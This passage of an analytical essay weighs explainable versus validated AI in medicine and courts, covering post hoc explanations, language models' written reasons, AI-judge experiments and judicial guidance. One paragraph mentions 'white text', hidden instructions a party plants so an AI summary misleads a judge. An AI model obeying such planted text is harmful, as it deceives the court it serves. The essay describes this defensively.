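London argues more broadly that medicine has never met the standard Swartout set. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the causes almost completely, but doctors often lack that understanding. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, setting out London's view, report that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood.

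Mistaken medical theories have also harmed patients. For a long time surgeons preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the alternatives, because they believed taking out as much as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. A similar mistake led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. London thinks that in cases like these, well-tested results deserve more trust than the theories offered to explain them.

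A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand accepts extra errors. With the invented figures above, a drop from 95% to 92% accuracy means 300 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that patients gain something in return. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as lethal, because accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee better health. That is true, but it shows only that a simpler model may do more good, and London asked for concrete assurance that it does.

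The mastectomy example is a better argument against Swartout than against Rudin. The surgeons had a false theory about cancer. Rudin wants to know how a model computes its output, and anyone can settle that by reading the model, even if doctors understand little about the disease.

AI also differs from drugs in ways that weaken the comparison. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while an AI system can behave differently with a new scanner or after an update. Drugs also go through clinical trials. Babic, Gerke and colleagues note in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most AI devices had until then reached the American market by being substantially equivalent to an earlier product, usually without a trial. London wants trials that measure patient outcomes, but Emanuel admits that such trials of autonomous AI are still rare, so London's argument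 supports far fewer of today's systems than it may seem to.

Durán and Jongsma give a philosophical account of why a good record might be enough. On their view, called *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing a system's results without knowing how it works, as long as it is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, medical staff can find out whether software that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable by testing it against known answers and real data, checking that its results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model, looking at how similar systems have fared in use, and asking experts.

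Durán and Jongsma also doubt that an explanation could do any better. If a second program explains what an opaque one is doing, the doctor has to trust the second program without understanding it, so the problem remains. This is a strong objection to separate explaining programs, but it doesn't apply to a list of three rules, which needs no second program to explain it. They also weaken their position when they count transparency as a further sign of reliability and even call it necessary, since reliabilism was supposed to make it unnecessary.

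In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the argument against fearing these algorithms compelling, but still see reasons for fear. Their first and most useful point is that a trustworthy result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Suppose software correctly warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Explaining how the algorithm works would not settle which doctor is right.

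For patients, the gap suggests that the most useful explanation is often about the treatment. Durán and Jongsma want the system or the doctor to present several options and their risks, so that patients can choose according to their own values. A patient who cares more about comfort than about living longer is badly served by software that offers only the treatment that prolongs life most, even if the patient understands every line of the code.

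### Explanations that only approximate the model

Post hoc explanations appeal to people who want to keep an opaque model's accuracy. Many come from a simpler model trained to imitate the opaque model's outputs. Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if the simpler model always agreed with the original, people could use it instead.

A model built to imitate another can also match its output but give the wrong reason for it. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record and doesn't use race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well using race. The resulting explanation, that the model rated a defendant as high-risk for being black, would be false. Heatmaps have a different weakness, which is that they can look almost the same for different answers. Rudin shows two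 for one picture of a dog, one for why it might be a husky and one for why it might be a flute.

Babic and colleagues say such methods give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and after an accident the explanation may mislead investigators. A rule that every medical AI must be explainable would also push developers towards models that are easy to imitate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to require clinical trials, at least for riskier devices.

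Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful, since scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. If an explanation lets a doctor predict how the system's output would change with different patient data, the doctor has a *functional understanding* of it, which helps in deciding how much weight to give it. They cite an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate, though other studies have found no benefit or even harm. An explanation can also help a doctor justify a decision when combined with what *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) calls institutional explanations, such as what the designers did to avoid bias and whether they worked with the system's intended users.

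This is a reasonable defence of explanations as an aid rather than a complete solution. But functional understanding also gives us a way to test an explanation, and the one about race fails that test. Anyone who believed it would expect a white defendant of the same age and record to get a lower score, but running the model on both defendants would show that they get the same score.

Babic and colleagues recommend letting users try variations in this way. A doctor could make a patient ten years older, or delete a diagnosis, and see whether the recommendation changes. This seems better than a post hoc explanation for checking a single decision, because the answer comes from the model itself. But it shows only how the model would respond, so if deleting asthma raises the predicted risk, the doctor can't infer from that what asthma does to a patient.

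### What a validated record leaves open

Even thorough validation gives little evidence of how an AI system will perform in new hospitals, with new equipment or on unusual patients. Explanations are most likely to help in these cases.

An AI system may be less reliable when it moves to a new hospital. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Local testing can reveal such a difference, but not its cause. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on X-rays taken with mobile machines. Hospitals tend to use those machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word would help the network at hospitals that do this and mislead it at those that don't. Rudin, a severe critic of post hoc explanations, thinks that even one of these would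 have exposed the problem. The clue was a visible word, though, which made it easier to spot. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite other research in which explanations could miss a false clue that nobody had suspected.

Sometimes a list of a model's inputs is enough to reveal a flaw. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) recounts an investigation of a sepsis model sold by the software company Epic. The model relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a sepsis test. Such a model can score well on accuracy while telling doctors little they don't know. Anyone who saw the test order among the inputs could have guessed the problem without learning how the model combined them.

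When the supplier changes the model, the old test results and explanations may no longer hold. Only new tests can show whether the new version works. Knowing what a model relies on can still help a hospital decide when to test again. If the staff know that their software relies on labels in the image, they will test it again when they buy new X-ray machines.

The most difficult case is the single unusual patient. Suppose a system was right in 98% of 5,000 test cases, only 12 of which involved a pregnant woman with a kidney transplant. Even if it got all 12 right, its true error rate for such women could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the next such patient. An explanation would help her doctor a lot if it showed that the system had not used the transplant in its decision, though so would a list of the facts the system had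 received. An explanation helps much less if the system did use the transplant, because the doctor then has to judge whether it was given the right weight, and may be worse at that than the system.

Together, these cases support disclosing a model's inputs, describing the patients it was tested on, and having experts inspect it before use. They give much weaker support to requiring an explanation for each diagnosis.

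### Whether machines face a double standard

Doctors can't fully explain their decisions either. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote the observation by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. London adds that doctors must constantly decide whether a trial's results apply to a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trial, relying on experience they often can't put into words. Human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring see no reason to hold a machine's explanations to a higher standard.

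The argument that doctors' reasoning is opaque too works well against anyone who would ban opaque AI altogether. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard point out that it is weaker against someone who simply prefers a readable system when one is available. If doctors' reasoning is opaque, that is a drawback of relying on doctors, and we needn't reproduce it where we have a choice.

There are also good reasons to treat people and machines differently. A model's faults have a wider reach, and a person's mistakes are often easier to correct. If a doctor has forgotten that a patient is pregnant and a colleague mentions it, the doctor will usually see at once what else has to change, but a risk score with no field for pregnancy can't take that into account.

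In other respects, machines are easier to examine than people. A hospital can have software diagnose 10,000 old cases in a week, or reassess a patient with one fact altered and no memory of the first assessment, which no doctor could do. It seems fair to require whatever kind of evidence is readily available from each, so that we question doctors about their reasons and test machines far more heavily than any doctor. This is a double standard of sorts, but it doesn't automatically favour either side.

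### Language models that write out their reasons

Most of these arguments date from when medical AI meant image classifiers and risk scores. Many diagnostic systems now run on language models, which can write a paragraph of reasons for anything they recommend. Swartout's doctor could ask such a system whether it had considered the patient's potassium and get a fluent answer that cited medical principles.

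Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply directly to written reasons, because it concerns a second model that imitates the first and could replace it if the imitation were perfect, and a paragraph of reasons isn't a model. Babic and colleagues' worry still applies, since the written reasons may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Experiments would have to measure how often this happens.

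How much it matters whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones depends on what the reader wants them for. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring give the example of a manager who rejects an improvement to the company's systems, citing a lack of money but really wanting to protect their own role. If the company is short of money, that is still a good reason to reject the improvement. Similarly, an AI might advise a lower dose and give the patient's failing kidneys as the reason. The doctor can look up the kidney test and the dosing guideline, and if both support the advice, it is well supported however the model arrived at it. Reasons that the doctor can verify may therefore be useful for checking a single decision even when they aren't the model's real reasons.

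Hackstadt describes a case in which Watson for Oncology recommended a drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although doctors use that drug only when it has. Watson supported the recommendation with a study showing that the drug worked. Hackstadt takes the case as a warning that explanations make bad advice more convincing. They can, but a doctor who checked the study instead of being reassured by the citation could have found the mistake by comparing the study's patients with the one in the clinic.

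Insincere reasons become a serious problem when somebody acts on them. A manager who falsely blames a lack of money for refusing a request would still say no if the company found the money. A patient refused an operation because of a weak heart might come back with a better heart test, only to be given a different reason. People need to know the real reasons for a decision to contest it or predict the next one. Running the case again with the new test result partly helps, because if the answer stays the same, the heart cannot have been the only obstacle.

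London's warning about theories applies even more strongly to language models. Radical mastectomy had a persuasive rationale, and a language model can supply one for almost any treatment. If the model outperforms its reader, the reader may also be unable to tell a good rationale from a bad one. A hospital therefore needs to validate a language model at least as thoroughly as a system that gives no reasons.

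Rudin's alternative is harder to use here, since a short list of rules can't hold a conversation with a patient. But the language model could be limited to taking the patient's history and entering the facts into a published risk score, which the doctor or the patient could then recalculate. Somebody would still have to check that the model had recorded the facts correctly.

### Decisions about who gets scarce treatment

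An interpretable model matters most when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Babic and colleagues oppose a general requirement for explanations, and they would accept an opaque model for detecting abnormal heart rhythms if it was more accurate. But when a model predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable one from the start, even if it was somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules fixed in advance.

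A patient who is refused dialysis has lost a place to somebody else, and can reasonably ask to see that the same rule applied to both of them. A good average record doesn't show this, and neither does a post hoc explanation, which might include a factor that the model never used. With a published score, the patient can check the calculation and point out a wrong entry. But under such a score, some machines may go to people who needed them less than the patients who were turned away, and Babic and colleagues don't say how many such mistakes would be too many.

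## Which parts of judging can be delegated

A correct diagnosis helps the patient whether or not anyone can explain it. But a patient who is refused dialysis can reasonably ask to see the rule behind the refusal. People who lose in court can usually demand more, because the judge owes them reasons, and a higher court may set aside a badly reasoned ruling even if the outcome was right.

Courts also seldom find out whether they were right, because most rulings can't be checked with anything like a biopsy or a second scan. An appeal only adds another legal opinion, which prevails because it comes from a higher court. To validate an AI judge, a court would mostly have to compare it with human judges, whose own accuracy nobody has measured.

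Some parts of judging are easier to verify than others. Anyone can recalculate the interest on a debt or work out whether a deadline has passed. The question of whether a defendant was at the scene of a crime also has a true answer, though it may come to light only if DNA evidence later clears a prisoner. Researchers can track what defendants do after release, so most studies of judges who overrule risk scores concern bail. But questions such as how long a sentence should be, or whether a company acted reasonably, may have several lawful answers.

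### Two experiments with judges and language models

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with a precedent (an earlier ruling on a similar question).

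The defendant swayed the judges, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The original study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), reports that the rates at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

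Each version had only about eight judges, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. The finding on precedent has more support. In Spamann (2021), *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal, and precedent again made no difference. However, Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so judges could lawfully have given it little weight.

Posner and Saran's second experiment (2026) used a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case, which turned mainly on whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which follows a fixed *rule* that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which follows a looser *standard* that the law of the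 state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies. Klerman and Spamann also varied the location of the accident and which side was more sympathetic.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Some of the judges made factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

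The judges did about as well as a coin toss would have, since there were only two possible answers, but they weren't necessarily guessing. An earlier version of Klerman and Spamann's paper reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. A judge who always did so would be right in about half of the versions of the case. According to the researchers' summary, posted on a law blog by Lutzi (2023), judges who should have applied the standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident.

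The comparison may somewhat overstate GPT-5's advantage. Federal judges usually have clerks to research a technical question like this one, and the experiment may have been in GPT-5's training data, since the original paper had been public for years. These points could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. GPT-5 outperformed the judges on the stated task of working out which state's law applied. Whether it would also make a better judge depends on whether every departure from the law is an error.

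### Whether departing from the law can be a virtue

Posner and Saran suspect that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025) quotes, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also note that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as law students do. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that 91 students at elite American law schools followed the law and not their sympathies in their decisions. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals are, unless law students are better judges than professionals.

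Experience may teach judges when a rule ought to bend, but it may also teach them bad habits, and comparing judges with students doesn't show which happened. Wise departures from the law should depend on something that matters. In the accident case, the judges didn't favour the more sympathetic side, so compassion for the more deserving party can't explain why so many of them departed from the law. In the war crimes case, sympathy did affect the decisions, but the judges' written reasons never mentioned it, so the parties and a higher court couldn't have challenged its influence.

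Sympathy for one litigant can also affect people who aren't in court. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an experiment in which judges considered a jail's policy of strip-searching all new inmates. The judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional if the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than if the plaintiff was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew the ruling would apply to every inmate.

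The argument for flexibility is stronger where the law leaves room for it. When a statute requires a judge to do what is "reasonable", considering the people involved is part of following the law. Scoring a judge against the most obvious reading of such a statute assumes that this reading is right.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case. The models largely did one or the other, mostly ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the law when told to decide justly. Asking them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

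Newer models may be better at striking a balance, though GPT-5's results in the accident case suggest that they have become more consistent in following the law rather than more flexible. If they behave like the models Katz and Zamir tested, whoever writes the instructions for an AI judge will decide how strictly it follows the law, which human judges now decide case by case. A legislature could make that choice openly, but it would be much harder to defend if a software company made it in a prompt that outsiders couldn't read.

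The models' decisions also varied far less than people's. This is mostly a gain, because the result depends less on which judge hears the case. But a model that misapplies a statute may do so in every case, whereas disagreement between judges can alert a higher court that the law is unclear.

Some people would count rigidity in a machine's favour. Textualists hold that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words, and Kieffaber (2026) argues that consistent textualists should welcome a machine judge. This argument requires the machine's reading to be stable, but small changes in a question's wording can alter a language model's answer about what a word means, and a litigant could exploit this.

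### The duty to state reasons

European judges must give reasons for their rulings. The European Court of Human Rights and the European Court of Justice both treat reasons as part of a fair trial, although neither Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights nor Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly requires them. The duty is fairly light, since judges must address only the arguments that could change the outcome and can sometimes simply endorse a lower court's reasoning. It is also a *formal* duty, meaning that a ruling must contain reasons but the European courts don't assess whether those reasons are correct. Brazil and Mexico impose a *substantive* duty, which calls for fuller reasoning.

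The duty serves three aims:

- Legitimacy. Judges are often unelected, and reasons show that they rely on the law rather than their own preferences.
- Transparency. The losing side can see why it lost and decide whether to appeal.
- Accountability. Judges who must publish their reasons have less freedom to act arbitrarily.

AI can work against each of these aims. If a judge relies on a company's software, the ruling may reflect the company's values or unrepresentative data. A judge who doesn't know how the software arrived at a suggestion can't explain it to the parties. If the judge copies a recommended sentence, it is unclear who should answer for it. The damage depends on how the judge uses AI, since pasting in a recommendation is much worse than having AI correct the grammar.

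Courts could require judges to explain their use of AI as well as their decision. A judge would disclose which system they used and why, at what stage, and what they asked it. They would say how they checked the output, how it affected their reasoning and whether it changed their first view of the case, and they would mark any passages the AI wrote. They would also describe the system, including its purpose, training and known weaknesses. UNESCO's guidelines for courts already recommend much of this. The EU's data protection law and its AI Act create some rights to an explanation, but these rights were not designed for judicial reasoning.

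Disclosures about how a judge used AI are easier to defend than technical ones. Judges will probably never know enough to explain a large neural network. Tools might help, but they produce approximations that can be wrong. Pages of technical detail could also bury the reasons that matter to the parties. Even some disclosures about use are difficult, because judges may not know whether they would have decided differently without the AI.

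A stricter duty could also lead to more appeals in countries such as Brazil and Mexico, where people often appeal merely because they disagree with the reasoning. Writing the disclosures would take up time that the AI was meant to save, and might shift responsibility for faulty software from the company to the judge. Courts could instead keep the prompts, outputs and version numbers on file, so that a higher court could examine them if a party complained. This would be less work, but a party can complain only if they know that the judge used AI, so the ruling would still have to say that.

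### Signing reasons that an AI wrote

Suppose a judge reads an AI's draft ruling, agrees with it and signs it. The judge has probably met Europe's formal duty to give reasons, because the text answers the parties' main arguments. Judges also sign drafts that their clerks wrote, and few people think those rulings lack reasons.

An AI's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision, as Posner objected in his lecture, but the same is true of people. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote about precedent and policy while their decisions followed their sympathies. Legal scholars disagree about whether judges must disclose their real motives or only give reasons that they believe justify the result. If judges had to disclose their real motives, many rulings that people wrote unaided would fail to meet the requirement.

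Stein (2026) argues that any computer can put words on a page, but that turning them into a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes "something more", which advocates of using language models have yet to identify. Part of it may be commitment to the reasons a judge gives. The judge should be prepared to apply them to the next similar case, even when the result is unwelcome, and must understand them to do so.

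What the judge did before the AI began writing therefore matters. If the judge had already decided the result and the grounds for it, and then used AI to put them into clear prose, the reasons are the judge's own. But if the judge had only a hunch and asked for a ruling to support it, the draft is weak evidence that the hunch was right, since the AI could probably have written a persuasive ruling for the other side. The judge could test the hunch by asking for that opposite ruling, and isn't ready to sign the first one without being able to say what is wrong with the second.

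### The skills a judge would need to keep

*Finding facts* means deciding what happened when the evidence conflicts. In *Judging AI* (2025), the judge in a challenge to a Texas election law describes testing an AI tool on the trial record. The record included about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Both the tool and an intern summarised how voters can cast a ballot from their car. The tool took seconds and drew on several witnesses, while the intern used one witness's testimony from a single day.

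However, only the intern's summary includes the facts that the process may take 45 minutes or more and that the disputed law requires anyone privately helping the voter to sign an oath. Either fact could matter in a challenge to that law. The tool linked each statement to its source, so a judge could easily have checked what it included. But the links don't show what it left out, so a summary is safer as a guide to the record than as a replacement for it.

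*Framing the issue* means working out which question the court has to answer. The same judge asked the tool, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a ruling on whether one restriction on canvassing violated free speech. Only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law and people who weren't challenging this restriction. To get better results, the judge had to write assumptions about the facts and claims into the prompt. The tool applied the same legal standard as the judge, but the judge suspected this was only because the side proposing that standard had filed more briefs.

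Current models would probably stick to the question much better than a 2024 model would. But a judge who leaves the framing to an AI may not notice that the framing follows one party's version of the dispute.

*Weighing* means deciding how much each consideration should count. *The art of judging in the era of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) warns of "discretion flattening", where a polished AI analysis makes one of several lawful outcomes look inevitable, even if the AI has made no mistake. If the law lists five factors without ranking them, no calculation can determine how to balance them, and Schwartz considers that weighing to be the judging itself.

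A persuasive brief can also narrow a judge's view of a case. Schwartz replies that people tend to trust advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm, but the research on algorithm aversion, discussed earlier in connection with doctors, suggests the opposite, especially for experts. A better reply may be that judges normally receive briefs from both sides, while an AI's analysis can come without an opposing one. Judges could partly fix this by writing down their own provisional view first, then asking the AI for the best case for each lawful outcome.

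*Writing* is also a way for judges to test their conclusions. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" because an argument that seemed sound in their heads fails when written down. Katz and Zamir's results offer some support for this, since having to give reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. A judge who hands over the writing therefore loses a check that the AI may not replace. Clerks and new judges would also lose practice, as junior lawyers do when they leave contracts to AI.

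Searching the record, correcting grammar and confirming that a cited case exists need none of these four skills. These tasks can safely go to AI because anyone can compare the result with the source. GPT-5's results make it plausible to delegate applying a clear rule to agreed facts next, particularly in small claims where the loser can ask for a human judge. But someone must first establish that the facts are agreed and the rule is clear, which requires fact-finding and framing.

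People may first delegate whole decisions to machines in private arbitration, where the parties choose who settles their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform that is meant to make decisions much cheaper and faster. The parties' consent resolves some worries about legitimacy, provided both sides had a real choice. This argument doesn't extend to criminal trials, because defendants don't agree to be tried.

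### What courts allow judges to do

In England and Wales, judges may use AI but remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) requires them always to read the underlying documents. It allows them to use AI to summarise text and for administrative work, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or to find new law that they can't verify. It also warns of "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document so that a computer can read them but a person can't. These could mislead a judge who relied on an AI summary of the document.

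English judges generally don't have to disclose the research or preparation behind a ruling, which is nearly the opposite of the stricter duty described above. So a litigant would have to trust that the judge had followed the guidance.

Lord Justice Birss, a Court of Appeal judge, uploads his rulings to the judiciary's secure chatbot after he finishes writing them, and it looks for inconsistencies and unclear passages, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). The chatbot isn't always right, but he finds that it makes his rulings better. "It's not judging the case," he said. Because he has already decided the case and written out his reasons, he has still tested his reasoning by writing and is well placed to reject a bad suggestion. The chatbot could still lead him to drop a sound argument, but a clerk reading the draft could do the same.

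Birss took the same position in a newer English statement, issued in October 2026. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may support the work of the courts but may not replace judicial decision-making.

Quebec's courts set stricter limits in 2026, after a newspaper reported that a judge's ruling cited cases that didn't exist. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, explains that judges there may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess whether a witness is credible, reason about the law, decide the outcome or draft the reasons.

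The English guidance discourages using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason will weaken as models improve. Quebec's rules instead rest on the principle that judging belongs exclusively to judges, so a more accurate model would give no reason to relax them. Anyone who wants a lasting limit needs a principle of this kind, but then has to justify it to litigants who might have received a more accurate ruling from a machine.

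In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, noted that the trial judge in the Texas election case had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI as an aid in an election case, though the court wasn't certain it was this one. In a passage that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, the court quoted a senator's view that AI must not replace legal judgement, and warned that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource their judgement to AI.

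The trial judge's account gives little sign of outsourcing. He used the tool to search the record during the case, but asked it for draft findings only after publishing his own. The Fifth Circuit's concern with public perception is reasonable, since courts depend on trust. But the court would not have commented if the judge had said nothing, so such remarks may discourage judges from disclosing their use of AI. The public would then know less about how judges use it.

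Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) found that over 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. One in three allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, while 20% formally prohibited it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. A litigant's exposure to AI therefore depends partly on which judge gets the case. National rules may not arrive soon, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving a prominent effort to write them. India, by contrast, has proposed regulations that would limit AI in its courts to assisting judges.

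The best evidence on what happens when judges get such tools comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year in districts where a typical share of judges had both JudgeGPT and the training specific to it.

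The specific training led judges to use the tool four times as much as the general course did. It also led them to ask for more help improving and summarising text, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. This is roughly the division of work the English guidance recommends, and it seems to have saved time without obvious harm. Appeals fell slightly and the writing improved slightly, but neither measure shows that the rulings were correct, since a clearly written mistake may be less likely to be appealed than a confusing one.

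## Evidence on whether human review improves a better AI's decisions

The Pakistani trial measured how many cases judges resolved with an AI assistant, but not whether they decided more of them correctly. To find out whether people improve an AI's decisions, researchers have to measure the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people who can see the AI's answer and overrule it. Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can show that people decide more accurately with AI, but not whether human review makes the AI's decisions more accurate.

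In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as in human review. To compare results across tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

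The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, outperforming the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination beat the people but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI. This comparison is a little unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores is often better partly by luck, but luck probably explains only part of a gap this size.

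One experiment in the collection tested several tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. The accuracy rates alone may explain some of the difference. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, then when only one was right, it would be the AI 69% of the time for hotel reviews and the person 61% of the time for birds.

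Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. As of October 2026 it included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

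### Physicians working with a language model

In one randomised trial, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model barely changed their scores for diagnostic reasoning. A similar trial tested decisions about managing patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues later gave the same cases to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, 2026). The table shows median scores.

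| Task | Physicians with usual sources | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (six cases) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Management (five cases) | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

In diagnosis, physicians did only slightly better with GPT-4 than without it, and GPT-4 alone did much better than physicians using it. In management, physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so their involvement neither improved nor worsened its results. Five or six cases are too few to show whether diagnosis and management differ in this way.

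Another limitation of these trials is that physicians could consult a chatbot but weren't given its finished answer to review. A physician who asked it only about drug interactions would never have seen its diagnosis. The diagnosis trial therefore shows that physicians can fail to benefit from a better tool, but not that they would wrongly override it.

In the *Science* study's test on 76 emergency patients, mentioned earlier, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses from the written record at three points. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often o1 and each of the first two physicians were right or very nearly right.

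| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead over the better physician shrank from about 12 points to 3 as more information came in. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that these were second opinions, not decisions made in real time. The physicians in the comparison also couldn't see or hear the patient.

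No physician worked with o1 in this test, so it can't show whether review would have helped. But o1 misdiagnosed about a third of patients on arrival, which leaves a lot for a reviewer to correct. By the earlier arithmetic, a physician would have reduced the number of errors if they were just over twice as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to replace a right one with a wrong one. At admission, the physician would have needed to be about 4.4 times as likely.

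*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced this improvement.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

In other trials, researchers deliberately give professionals some wrong advice to measure directly how many errors they catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

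Radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

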